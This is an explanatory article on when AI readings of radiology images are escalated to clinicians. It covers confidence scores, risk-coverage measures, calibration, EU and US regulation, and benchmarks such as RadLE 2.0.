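# When an AI reading of a medical image should go to a clinician: signals, rules and data for escalation in radiology

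## When an AI reading goes to a clinician

Radiologists are doctors who specialise in reading X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, and they write a report on each one. Software built on neural networks can now do part of that reading. Much of it works on mammograms (breast X-rays) and chest radiographs (chest X-rays). The US total for chest radiographs is 70 million a year, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). According to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed count, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of AI devices held 1,430 records at the end of 2025, and the agency's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them. An authorisation lets a company sell a product, but the count does not measure how many hospitals use one or whether patients benefit.

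All of this software makes mistakes, so a hospital that uses it has to decide which of its readings a clinician will check. An escalation rule is a procedure for deciding this case by case. It takes one or more signals about a case and returns either "accept", meaning the AI output stands without a clinician's reading, or "escalate", meaning a clinician reads the image. (Papers also write "defer" or "refer" for "escalate".) The rule can only use signals that are available when the image comes in, so it can't use a number that depends on a radiologist's outline of the tumour. Such outlines are available for old research images but not for a new mammogram, and a radiologist would have to look at the mammogram to draw one.

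### What the software returns

A typical model computes a score between 0 and 1 from the image's pixels for each finding on its list. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes 0 as certainty that disease is absent and 1 as certainty that it is present. The developer or the hospital picks a threshold, and the software reports the finding as present when the score reaches it.

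Suppose a model scores a chest radiograph at 0.91 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), 0.48 for a lung nodule and 0.02 for a fracture, with a threshold of 0.5 for all three. The screen will show pneumothorax as "present" and the other two as "absent", even though the nodule score was just below the threshold. The simplest escalation rules use the scores themselves, which are lost when the threshold turns them into labels.

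Some products also return a location. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect draws boxes around suspicious regions, while others return a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to the output. The newest products write prose. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported that the FDA had given breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up access, to two devices that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Aidoc (2026) announced one such designation the same day, for First Read, and said that clinicians would keep oversight and final approval. A drafted report may contain a dozen statements, any of which can be wrong, so it is much less clear what a single score for the whole report would mean.

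Even with plain scores, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. If a model is right 99% of the time on each of ten findings and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right on only about 90% of radiographs. The same software can therefore have an error rate of 1% per finding and about 10% per patient.

### Aid, worklist, or reading alone

Hospitals can use these outputs in three ways. The first is as an aid to a clinician, who reads every image with the AI output alongside. qXR-Detect, for example, is an aid for emergency physicians, family doctors and radiologists. When the software is used this way, an AI error can affect the patient only if the clinician accepts it.

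The software can also reorder the worklist, the queue of images waiting to be read. A clinician still reads every image, but in a different order. AuntMinnie's *Envisionit receives FDA clearance for Radify system* describes a product that flags pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and, by the company's account, alerts staff within three seconds on average. The FDA's record for Annalise Enterprise, which it cleared on 3 March 2026, lists that product in the same class, "triage and notification" software.

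In the remaining use, the software reads some cases alone, and escalation matters most here because it determines whether a clinician looks at a case at all. People easily confuse escalation with triage, the radiologists' term for ordering the worklist, because the same score can be used for both. Triage only changes when a clinician looks at the case.

Take a small pneumothorax that the model scores at 0.1, in effect a confident "absent". With triage software the image keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and a radiologist finds the pneumothorax some hours later than would have been ideal. With software that accepts low scores, the patient gets a normal report and nobody looks at the image again unless symptoms bring the patient back. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, call such a case a silent failure: the output is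 wrong, and its confidence score is high. A confidence score is any number, computed without the true answer, that is meant to be higher when the output is correct. (A department with a backlog of several weeks blurs the distinction, since an image at the bottom of that queue may wait so long that the delay does the same damage.)

Rules for letting an AI read alone differ in which cases they leave to it. CoDoC, the research system that Dvijotham and Cemgil describe, accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high and sends cases in between to a clinician. In simulations on historical records that let the AI act alone some of the time, CoDoC cut the number of cases for clinicians by two thirds, but no clinic used the system. A more cautious rule accepts only low scores, where the image looks normal, and escalates everything else. One practical reason for this is that a patient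 with a positive finding will need a clinician anyway. In countries where two radiologists read each breast screening mammogram, software can replace one of them while a person still sees every image.

### Counting the errors a rule lets through

If an AI reads 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong, the error rate is 6% when every output stands. If a rule escalates 200 of those cases, including 36 of the 60 errors, 24 errors remain in the 800 accepted cases, or 3%.

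Escalating 200 cases at random would include about 12 errors, since the AI is wrong on 6% of cases. About 48 errors would remain among the 800 cases unread by a clinician, so the error rate there would still be 6%. The drop from 6% to 3% is therefore due to the signal.

Coverage is the share of all cases that the rule accepts, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases, here 3%. The two figures belong together, because a rule that accepts only the ten easiest cases in the thousand may well have a selective risk of zero, at a coverage of 1%. With coverage fixed at 80%, the possible results run as follows:

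| How the 200 escalated cases are picked | Errors among the 200 | Errors left among the 800 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 12 | about 48 | 6% |
| By the rule in the example | 36 | 24 | 3% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The improvement takes clinicians' time, and the AI had already read 164 of their 200 cases correctly. Selective risk also leaves out clinicians' own mistakes. If they misread 10 of their 200 cases, patients are exposed to 34 errors in all. The measure also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer harms a patient far more than a false alarm does.

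Most signals are graded, so the hospital can move the cut-off. The rule accepts a case when its confidence score *c* is at least the cut-off *t*. Raising *t* lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible *t*. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's overall error rate, which is 6% in the example. The rule above is another point on the curve, at 80% coverage and 3% risk. An uninformative score gives a flat line at 6%, apart from chance fluctuation.

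Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Bungert and colleagues explain this area as the average error rate among the remaining cases as cases are removed one by one, least confident first. For a model with 6% errors, the area is about 6% if cases are removed in random order and about 0.2% if every error is removed before any correct output.

Their own figures for chest radiographs are far higher. They pooled three public collections of images and used the probability the model assigned to its own answer as the confidence score. The area was 15.3% on images that resembled the training data. It rose to 23.1%, averaged over two tests, when the test images came from a collection the model had not trained on. Such a difference between training images and later ones is called a distribution shift, and a new hospital or scanner can cause one. The area depends on both the accuracy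 of the model and the quality of the score, so a decline in either or both could explain the rise.

Failure-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the quality of the confidence score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

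The example contains enough to work one out, if all that anyone knows about a case is whether the rule accepted it:

- Of the 940 correct outputs, the rule accepted 776, a proportion of 0.83.
- Of the 60 wrong ones, it escalated 36, a proportion of 0.60.
- A random correct output therefore beats a random wrong one outright about half the time, because 0.83 × 0.60 is roughly 0.50.
- In a further 43% of pairs both cases fall on the same side of the cut-off. Each tie counts as half a win, which brings the total to about 0.71.

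Papers on diagnostic software usually report a different AUROC, which measures how well the score separates patients with a disease from patients without it. A model can do well on this measure even if its output gives little indication of which answers are wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that among outputs with a stated 80% chance of being right, 80 in 100 are right. Bungert and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many silent failures. If the model in the example attached "94% sure" to every one of its 1,000 outputs, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 940 of them are right, but its scores would give no reason to escalate one case rather than another. Conversely, poorly calibrated scores can still identify the right cases to escalate. If a model ranks all its errors below all its correct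 outputs, halving every score makes the stated probabilities wrong, but a rule that escalates the lowest 200 still picks the same 200 cases.

### What regulators allow

For some years, companies in Europe have been allowed to sell software that reads images without a radiologist. The company Oxipit said that its product ChestLink had obtained EU clearance to read chest radiographs this way, according to *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, a 2022 news story reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev. ChestLink reports only radiographs in which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the others to radiologists. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, describes a September 2026 certification that lets the company Vara report normal screening mammograms in 32 European countries with no direct review by a radiologist.

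Both accounts come from the press, and the exact permission depends on the wording of the certificates. The software itself classifies examinations as normal, so the normal group includes any mammogram with a cancer that it missed. Permission to report normal examinations therefore includes permission to apply an escalation rule that determines which examinations go to a clinician.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation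 bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to read every image. By contrast, it requires two competent people, with some exceptions, to separately confirm each match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. On a plain reading, then, it allows an AI reading in radiology to be accepted without a clinician seeing it. Since no one can reverse an output they haven't seen, oversight of these cases has to consist of choosing the escalation rule, later checking a sample of the cases it accepted, and being able to switch the software off.

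None of this binds medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies the duties to high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation from 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this group includes AI medical devices. The Omnibus removed machinery from the relevant list but kept medical devices on it. A device already on the market by that date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

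The duties may never take effect for radiology in this form. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping a power to write specific rules for them later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a position that supports removing the overlap between the AI Act and the medical device rules, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Calea Europeană expected the full Parliament to vote in its session of 14–17 December, followed by negotiations with the member states' governments.

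In the United States, one has to infer the FDA's position on reading without a radiologist from what the agency reviews and refuses. An October 2025 petition asked it to exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket notification, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA listed four device types in a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal: diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer, medical image analyzers, triage and notification software, and detection and diagnosis software. Three of the four have "assisted" or "aided" in their full names.

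The agency denied the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* adds that the petition would have let manufacturers decide for themselves what their devices' risks required. The refusal concerns review before sale, so it is only indirect evidence about autonomy, but an agency with these concerns about software that assists a reader seems likely to have them about software that works without one. Newer guidance does not offer a way to avoid review either. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says that any product that analyses images directly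 remains a regulated medical device.

Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America had asked the FDA not to develop a regulatory pathway for autonomous software for the time being. Their definition of autonomous software included software that identifies normal examinations, which Oxipit and Vara sell in Europe. Some hospital managers want to move faster. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that it "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation permitted it.

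## Confidence reported by the model

The easiest signals to obtain for an escalation rule come from the model itself. Labels with a probability near 0 or 1 are usually right more often than those with a probability near the threshold, so the probability can serve as a confidence score. Other scores come from running a network several times and measuring how much its outputs vary.

### Computing the scores

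A network that chooses between several answers ends in a layer with one raw number, or logit, for each of them. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the model assigns to any answer, and it is the usual baseline in research on failure detection. For one finding on a radiograph, the only answers are "present" and "absent", so the maximum is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of "present".

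The distance to the decision threshold *θ* is |*p* − *θ*|. Some researchers instead use the margin between the two highest logits, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a margin as the baseline for heatmaps to improve on.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers. For a yes-or-no finding it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

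This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5, so a rule escalates the cases with high entropy. For the radiograph with scores of 0.91, 0.48 and 0.02 and a threshold of 0.5, the three measures come out as follows:

| Finding | *p* | Label | Maximum probability | Distance to threshold | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.91 | present | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
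| Lung nodule | 0.48 | absent | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 0.02 | absent | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

All three mark the nodule as the least certain label and the fracture as the most certain. With *θ* at 0.5, they rank yes-or-no cases identically because each depends only on how far *p* lies from 0.5. Consistent with this, Bungert and colleagues found that maximum softmax probability and entropy gave the same area under the risk-coverage curve, to the last printed digit, on each of their two binary tasks, skin lesions and lung nodules.

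The measures can disagree when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a model that names organs on CT gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two organs in one image. In another image it gives 0.5 to one organ and 0.1 to each of five others. The maximum probability is 0.5 for both images. Entropy is 1 bit for the first image and about 2.2 bits for the second, so the second is less certain by that measure. The gap between the top two probabilities is 0 for the first image and 0.4 for the second, so the first is less certain by the gap.

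They also differ when the developer moves the threshold away from 0.5. A screening product may use a low threshold, say 0.2, to miss fewer cancers, though this raises more false alarms. A score of 0.21 then gives "present" and a score of 0.19 gives "absent". Both are 0.01 from the threshold, but the probability of the chosen label is 0.21 for the first and 0.81 for the second. If the model is well calibrated, 79 in 100 images that score 0.21 are false alarms. Entropy does not depend on the threshold. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) left an entropy score out of its chest X-ray and retina tests because the threshold there was not 0.5.

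The remaining two scores need more than one run. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Suppose five networks score one patient's nodule at 0.47, 0.48, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.49, and another patient's nodule at 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.48 for both patients, so every score in the table above is the same for both. The standard deviation is under 0.01 for the first patient and 0.38 for the second.

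Entropy can express the same difference. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into an aleatoric part, which stems from ambiguity in the image, and an epistemic part, which stems from what the model has failed to learn. The usual estimate of the aleatoric part is the average of the networks' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder. Both nodules have a total entropy of 1.00 bit. Nearly all of it is aleatoric for the first patient, but for the second, 0.50 bits are epistemic because the networks disagree.

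Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates the effect of several networks with only one. The software runs that network perhaps ten times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, and records the mean and spread of the outputs.

Test-time augmentation alters the image without changing the network. The software rotates the image by a degree or two, brightens it or adds a little noise, and checks whether the network's answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, define two measures of how stable the output is. Label stability is the share of altered copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the maximum probability.

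Suppose the model scores the nodule at 0.46, 0.52, 0.47, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.49 on six altered copies of the radiograph. Two of the six labels change to "present", so label stability is 0.67, but the confidence deviation is only about 0.02. The copy that moved from 0.48 to 0.52 changed its label, but its maximum probability stayed at 0.52, so it adds nothing to the deviation. Kalita and Singh acknowledge this weakness and report the two measures side by side.

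### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

Network probabilities are often too extreme, and developers commonly correct them after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all logits by one constant *T*, chosen so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on a set of labelled cases. With *T* = 2, the score changes from 0.91 to 0.76 for the pneumothorax, from 0.48 to 0.49 for the nodule and from 0.02 to 0.125 for the fracture. Maximum probability falls from 0.91 to 0.76, from 0.52 to 0.51 and from 0.98 to 0.875, respectively. The ranking by maximum probability stays the same, with the fracture first and the nodule last.

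In a binary task this holds for any set of cases, because failure-detection AUROC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on the order of the confidence scores, and a strictly increasing function of the confidence preserves that order. To escalate exactly the same patients, the hospital only has to lower its cut-off for accepting a reading from 0.80 to 0.67.

Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Two models give the same labels and rank the cases by confidence in the same order, but the second model's confidence scores all fall between 0.9 and 1. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over bins of cases, was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both models had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.82.

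Some recalibration methods change the order of cases by confidence. Platt scaling rescales the logits and adds a constant, which moves confidence in "present" and "absent" labels in opposite directions. For example, a "present" at *p* = 0.85 has lower confidence than an "absent" at *p* = 0.10 (0.85 against 0.90). Adding 0.5 to both logits raises confidence in the "present" to about 0.90 and lowers confidence in the "absent" to about 0.85, so the "absent" becomes the less certain of the two. A rule that accepts only low values of *p* isn't affected, because the order of *p* stays the same. Correcting each hospital's outputs separately can also reorder cases when they are pooled.

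When a model chooses among three or more answers, even temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, if one image's top logit is 1 above the other two, and a second image's top logit is 0.4 above the next and far above the third, their maximum probabilities are 0.58 and 0.60. Halving the temperature changes these to 0.79 and 0.69.

In practice, temperature scaling often has a negligible effect on how well the confidence score identifies failures. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports a test on 25,596 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in which temperature scaling cut the score's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.0015, but the AUROC for detecting failures only went from 0.401 to 0.400. Both AUROC values are worse than guessing, and the definition of failure may be partly responsible. The test counted as failures the quarter of images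 with the largest squared error between the stated probabilities and the truth, whether or not any label was wrong. If "confidence" means the highest probability over all the findings, a normal radiograph with every score near zero would also count as low-confidence even though the model had read it correctly.

### Benchmarks on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether confidence scores that need more computation are worth using over simpler ones. They trained networks on six public collections: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs on abdominal CT, pneumonia-like opacities on chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and retinal photographs. They compared nine scores, including maximum softmax probability, dropout, ensembles, and an extra network that learns to predict the main network's confidence in the true answer. They used the same architecture and dropout training throughout so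 that a better classifier would not be mistaken for a better score, and they repeated the training five times.

None of the other eight scores consistently beat maximum softmax probability. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result with two other network architectures for the scores they could rerun. The ensembles show why the controls mattered, because they made better predictions without being consistently better at ranking their own errors. They raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2% and the AUROC for disease on the retina photographs from 0.899 to 0.918. The evidence is thinnest for breast ultrasound, where the test set was a fifth of 780 images, or about 156.

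Failure-detection AUROC exceeded 0.75 on all six collections, which is well above chance but leaves many errors undetected. If the confidence scores of correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means that a rule that accepts 80% of the correct outputs also accepts about 45% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 cases with 60 errors, this rule would escalate about 221 cases and leave 27 errors among the 779 it accepts, so the error rate among accepted cases would be 3.5%, down from 6% overall. Bernhardt and colleagues also set the threshold to accept 80% of correct outputs, and they described the share of wrong outputs accepted as very high on most of their collections.

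Their test images came from much the same sources as their training images, apart from the colon tissue. Bungert and colleagues added distribution shifts. They corrupted images with blur, noise or changes of brightness, held back whole hospitals or laboratory batches for testing, and held back particular variants of a disease. The table gives their area under the risk-coverage curve for maximum softmax probability, in per cent, where lower is better:

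| Images | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or batch | New disease variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | not tested | 12.1 |

The skin result is the most alarming. The classifier and its confidence score worked almost perfectly until they were tested only on two kinds of lesion missing from the training data, one benign and one malignant. About half of the accepted answers were then wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. The best of the nine scores in that test reached 45.5.

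Averaging the softmax output over dropout runs was the best method overall, but only by a small margin, with 14.9 against 15.3 on unshifted chest radiographs and 22.1 against 23.1 on those from a new source. Some results also reversed between sets of images, which the averages don't show. One score ranked first on skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York but fell behind on those from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. On chest radiographs, dropout made results worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones. A good result at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to which score another should use, so each hospital has to compare the candidates on its own images.

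Bernhardt and colleagues avoided the risk-coverage curve because it also reflects the classifier's accuracy. Bungert and colleagues followed *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) in preferring the curve for that same property, since errors from both the classifier and the score affect patients. Each choice is right for its purpose. A researcher choosing between scores for a fixed model needs the AUROC, whereas a hospital choosing between products should compare how many errors remain at the coverage it plans to use.

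pstnmz's *FailCatcher*, the public code for a 2026 preprint by Steinmetz and colleagues, widens the comparison to eight collections of small medical images and three external test sets (abdominal CT, tissue slides and skin lesions). It includes the scores above, a search for the most useful set of image alterations, distances inside the network between a new image and the training images, and a combination of several scores. Its licence allows research use only.

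Kalita and Singh, writing in October 2026, give a reason why altering the image adds so little. If the top logit is 2.0 and the runner-up is 1.2, the margin is 0.8, and an alteration can change the label only by closing a gap of at least 0.8 between the top logit and another. In general, a label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the size of the change in the logits. A flip therefore means that the margin was small, the logits moved a lot, or both. The run on the original image already gives the margin, so runs on altered images can help only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same margin.

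On unaltered test images, the size of the movement was barely better than chance at predicting errors among predictions with similar margins (AUROC 0.515). Over 201 evaluations on natural and medical images, the combined consistency score ranked errors less well on average than maximum softmax probability in every family of models. For one large group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Consistency was useful when something had distorted the confidence itself. It separated deliberately attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax. It also helped with noisy natural images, but that gain didn't carry over to other kinds of shift.

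For a model that returns probabilities, the simplest confidence score is still the sensible starting point. Before adopting ensembles or repeated runs, a department should check on its own cases that they rank errors better than that score does.

### Abstaining on one finding at a time

A model may be sure about one finding on a radiograph and unsure about another. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) computes the entropy of each finding but accepts the whole image if at least one finding passes. Under that rule, a radiograph with scores of 0.91 for pneumothorax and 0.48 for a nodule can be accepted because the pneumothorax finding passes.

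A paper that seems to be a later version of the same study drops this rule and has the software abstain on individual findings. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reported on the version in the journal *Scientific Reports* in November. When the entropy of a finding exceeds a calibrated cut-off, the software gives no answer for that finding and leaves it to a radiologist. The cut-off can be the same for all findings or different for each.

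The measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy patients that the model labels correctly. At 70% coverage, it rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for each of four findings on the NIH images, and balanced error (1 minus balanced accuracy) fell by 25% to 36%. The June manuscript, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), reported gains of 0.04 to 0.09 on 11,212 NIH images and found that the benefit held on images from two other collections.

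A reduction of a third is considerable, but the error was high to begin with. Assuming the smallest absolute reduction was also the smallest percentage reduction, balanced error was between 0.25 and 0.28 before abstention and between 0.16 and 0.21 after it. Few hospitals would accept answers with that error rate without a clinician's review.

The saving in clinicians' time is also smaller than 70% coverage suggests, because a radiologist has to open the image if the model abstains on any of the four findings. If abstentions were independent, the model would report all four findings on 0.7⁴, or 24%, of radiographs, and the other 76% would still go to a radiologist. Abstentions probably cluster on difficult images, which would make the share with all four reported higher than 24%, but it can't exceed 70%.

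### Models that answer in words

General-purpose models that accept both images and text return a written answer, and there are three common ways to attach a confidence score to it. The first uses the probabilities of the tokens, the words or pieces of words from which the model builds its answer. The second asks the model to state its confidence as a number. The third runs the same question several times and measures agreement. If seven of ten runs answer "pneumonia", two "oedema" and one "tumour", the agreement is 0.7. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, here about 1.16 bits. (Agreement between runs of one model is a different signal from agreement between different models, which may have learned from different data.)

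*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such scores on 12 models. Each model answered each multiple-choice question ten times. The questions covered 1,680 medical images of eight kinds, including X-rays, CT and MRI. The models' accuracy was low, between 34% and 47%.

The probability of the chosen answer's letter was among the best scores at ranking errors for 11 of the 12 models, although it needs only one run. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for agreement across runs. Scores tended to work worse where the model was less accurate, which is where a hospital most needs them. The two models built for medicine were the worst calibrated, and no score had an AUROC above 0.58 on either.

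*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking in a different setting. Its model takes a patient's history, orders tests and scans, reads the results and writes a diagnosis, but never views the images themselves. It was right in 84% of 551 acute cases. When the rule accepted the half of the cases with the highest token probability, about 28 of roughly 275 accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with about three when it accepted the half with the best agreement across five complete consultations.

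The form of the answer may explain much of this conflict. A multiple-choice answer depends on a single letter, whose probability is close to a softmax probability over the options. A written diagnosis has many tokens, and their probabilities also depend on how common the wording is. Fazla and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. On all 12 models, averaging over all the tokens of an answer ranked errors worse than using the letter alone, though sometimes only slightly. Repeating a whole consultation also lets the model order different tests, which repeating a question about one fixed image does not. Drafted radiology reports are long but depend on one fixed image, so neither result settles which score is better for them.

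When Qiu and colleagues asked for confidence as a number between 0 and 1, more than 60% of the cases received either 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted to accept half of its cases would have to choose at random among those with the same score. With a target of 98% correct among accepted cases, the share that could be accepted varied between 40% and 60% depending only on how ties were broken.

Qiu and colleagues got better results by asking the same model a different question. They hid the diagnosis and the reasoning from it and had it rate, on a five-step scale, whether the collected evidence was sufficient for any diagnosis. They then computed a score from the probabilities the model gave to the five steps. The score was different for each of the 551 cases. It matched five-run agreement, with about three errors in the accepted half, and used roughly a fifth of the computation. On a second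 set of cases, all with acute abdominal pain, five-run agreement did better, with 99.0% correct in the accepted half against 96.7% for the score.

A model that answers in words could also decline to answer, if its instructions allow it. Fazla and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply because the models kept choosing one of the wrong options, and their uncertainty barely rose. The same situation often arises in clinical practice, where the list of possible diagnoses may not include the right one. However, uncertainty on the original question did help to predict which answers would fail after the change.

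### RadLE 2.0

A benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India directly scores a model's decision to decline. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version in September 2025 and compared leading models with human readers on difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Google model had reached 51% by November, ahead of the trainees' 45%.

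The second version, from July 2026, has 200 cases. The lab tested 16 models on it and compared them with a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model rates its confidence in an answer from 0 to 4 and may write "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns the full 10 points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points.

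The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered all 200 cases with full confidence would need about 149 right answers to match the radiologists and about 138 to match the model. The best models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists. Much of the gap in scores therefore comes from confidence that didn't match whether the answers were right.

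According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Although the models could write "I don't know", those with open weights and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

However, the scoring sets a low bar for answering. If a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, a full-confidence answer gains points on average when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. More generally, if an error loses *L* times as many points as a correct answer earns, answering gains points on average when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). A hospital that wants 95% of its accepted readings to be correct is in effect setting *L* at 19. A model tuned to do well on RadLE 2.0 could therefore answer many cases that this hospital would want it to escalate.

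The benchmark also has a handover index, which is closer to the decision to escalate a case. It combines the reliability of the answers the model gives alone, the share of cases it answers alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. The first two correspond to selective risk and coverage, and the third is related to the share of errors that an escalation rule escalates. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on this index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, so neither accuracy nor points alone identified the model that was best at handing cases over. A hospital would need to see the components separately before relying on the index, because a model that answers few cases very reliably could score about the same as one that answers many cases less reliably.

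### Errors made with high confidence

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 radiographs a 0.02 probability of fracture. About 20 of those patients have a fracture. The model labels all 1,000 "absent" with a confidence of 0.98, and no rule that uses only that probability can separate the 20 from the other 980. The hospital can accept all the labels and miss about 20 fractures, or it can escalate all the radiographs and have clinicians read about 980 without a fracture. Better calibration wouldn't help, since 0.98 is already correct.

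Ensembles and altered images can help only if the answer varies more for the 20 than for the 980. It often doesn't, because the cause of the error tends to be the same in every run. Bungert and colleagues found malignant skin lesions from a new hospital that were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. Inside the network these images lay deep among the benign ones. Rotating such an image by two degrees leaves it looking benign, and five networks that learned from the same photographs are likely to make the same mistake. Kalita and Singh saw a similar pattern in models for retinal scans, where many wrong predictions were stable under every alteration. (A few confident errors may be no errors at all: Bungert and colleagues suspected that the reference label was wrong in one of their most extreme cases.)

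Repeated runs of a language model have the same limitation. Qiu and colleagues found that five runs could all produce the same wrong diagnosis when the record lacked a key imaging result or the patient had an unusual form of a disease. A rule based on agreement between runs would have accepted such a case.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that models combining several kinds of patient data assigned low uncertainty to wrong predictions and high uncertainty to correct ones, particularly for rare conditions with few examples in the data. Common overall measures hid the problem because frequent conditions dominate an average.

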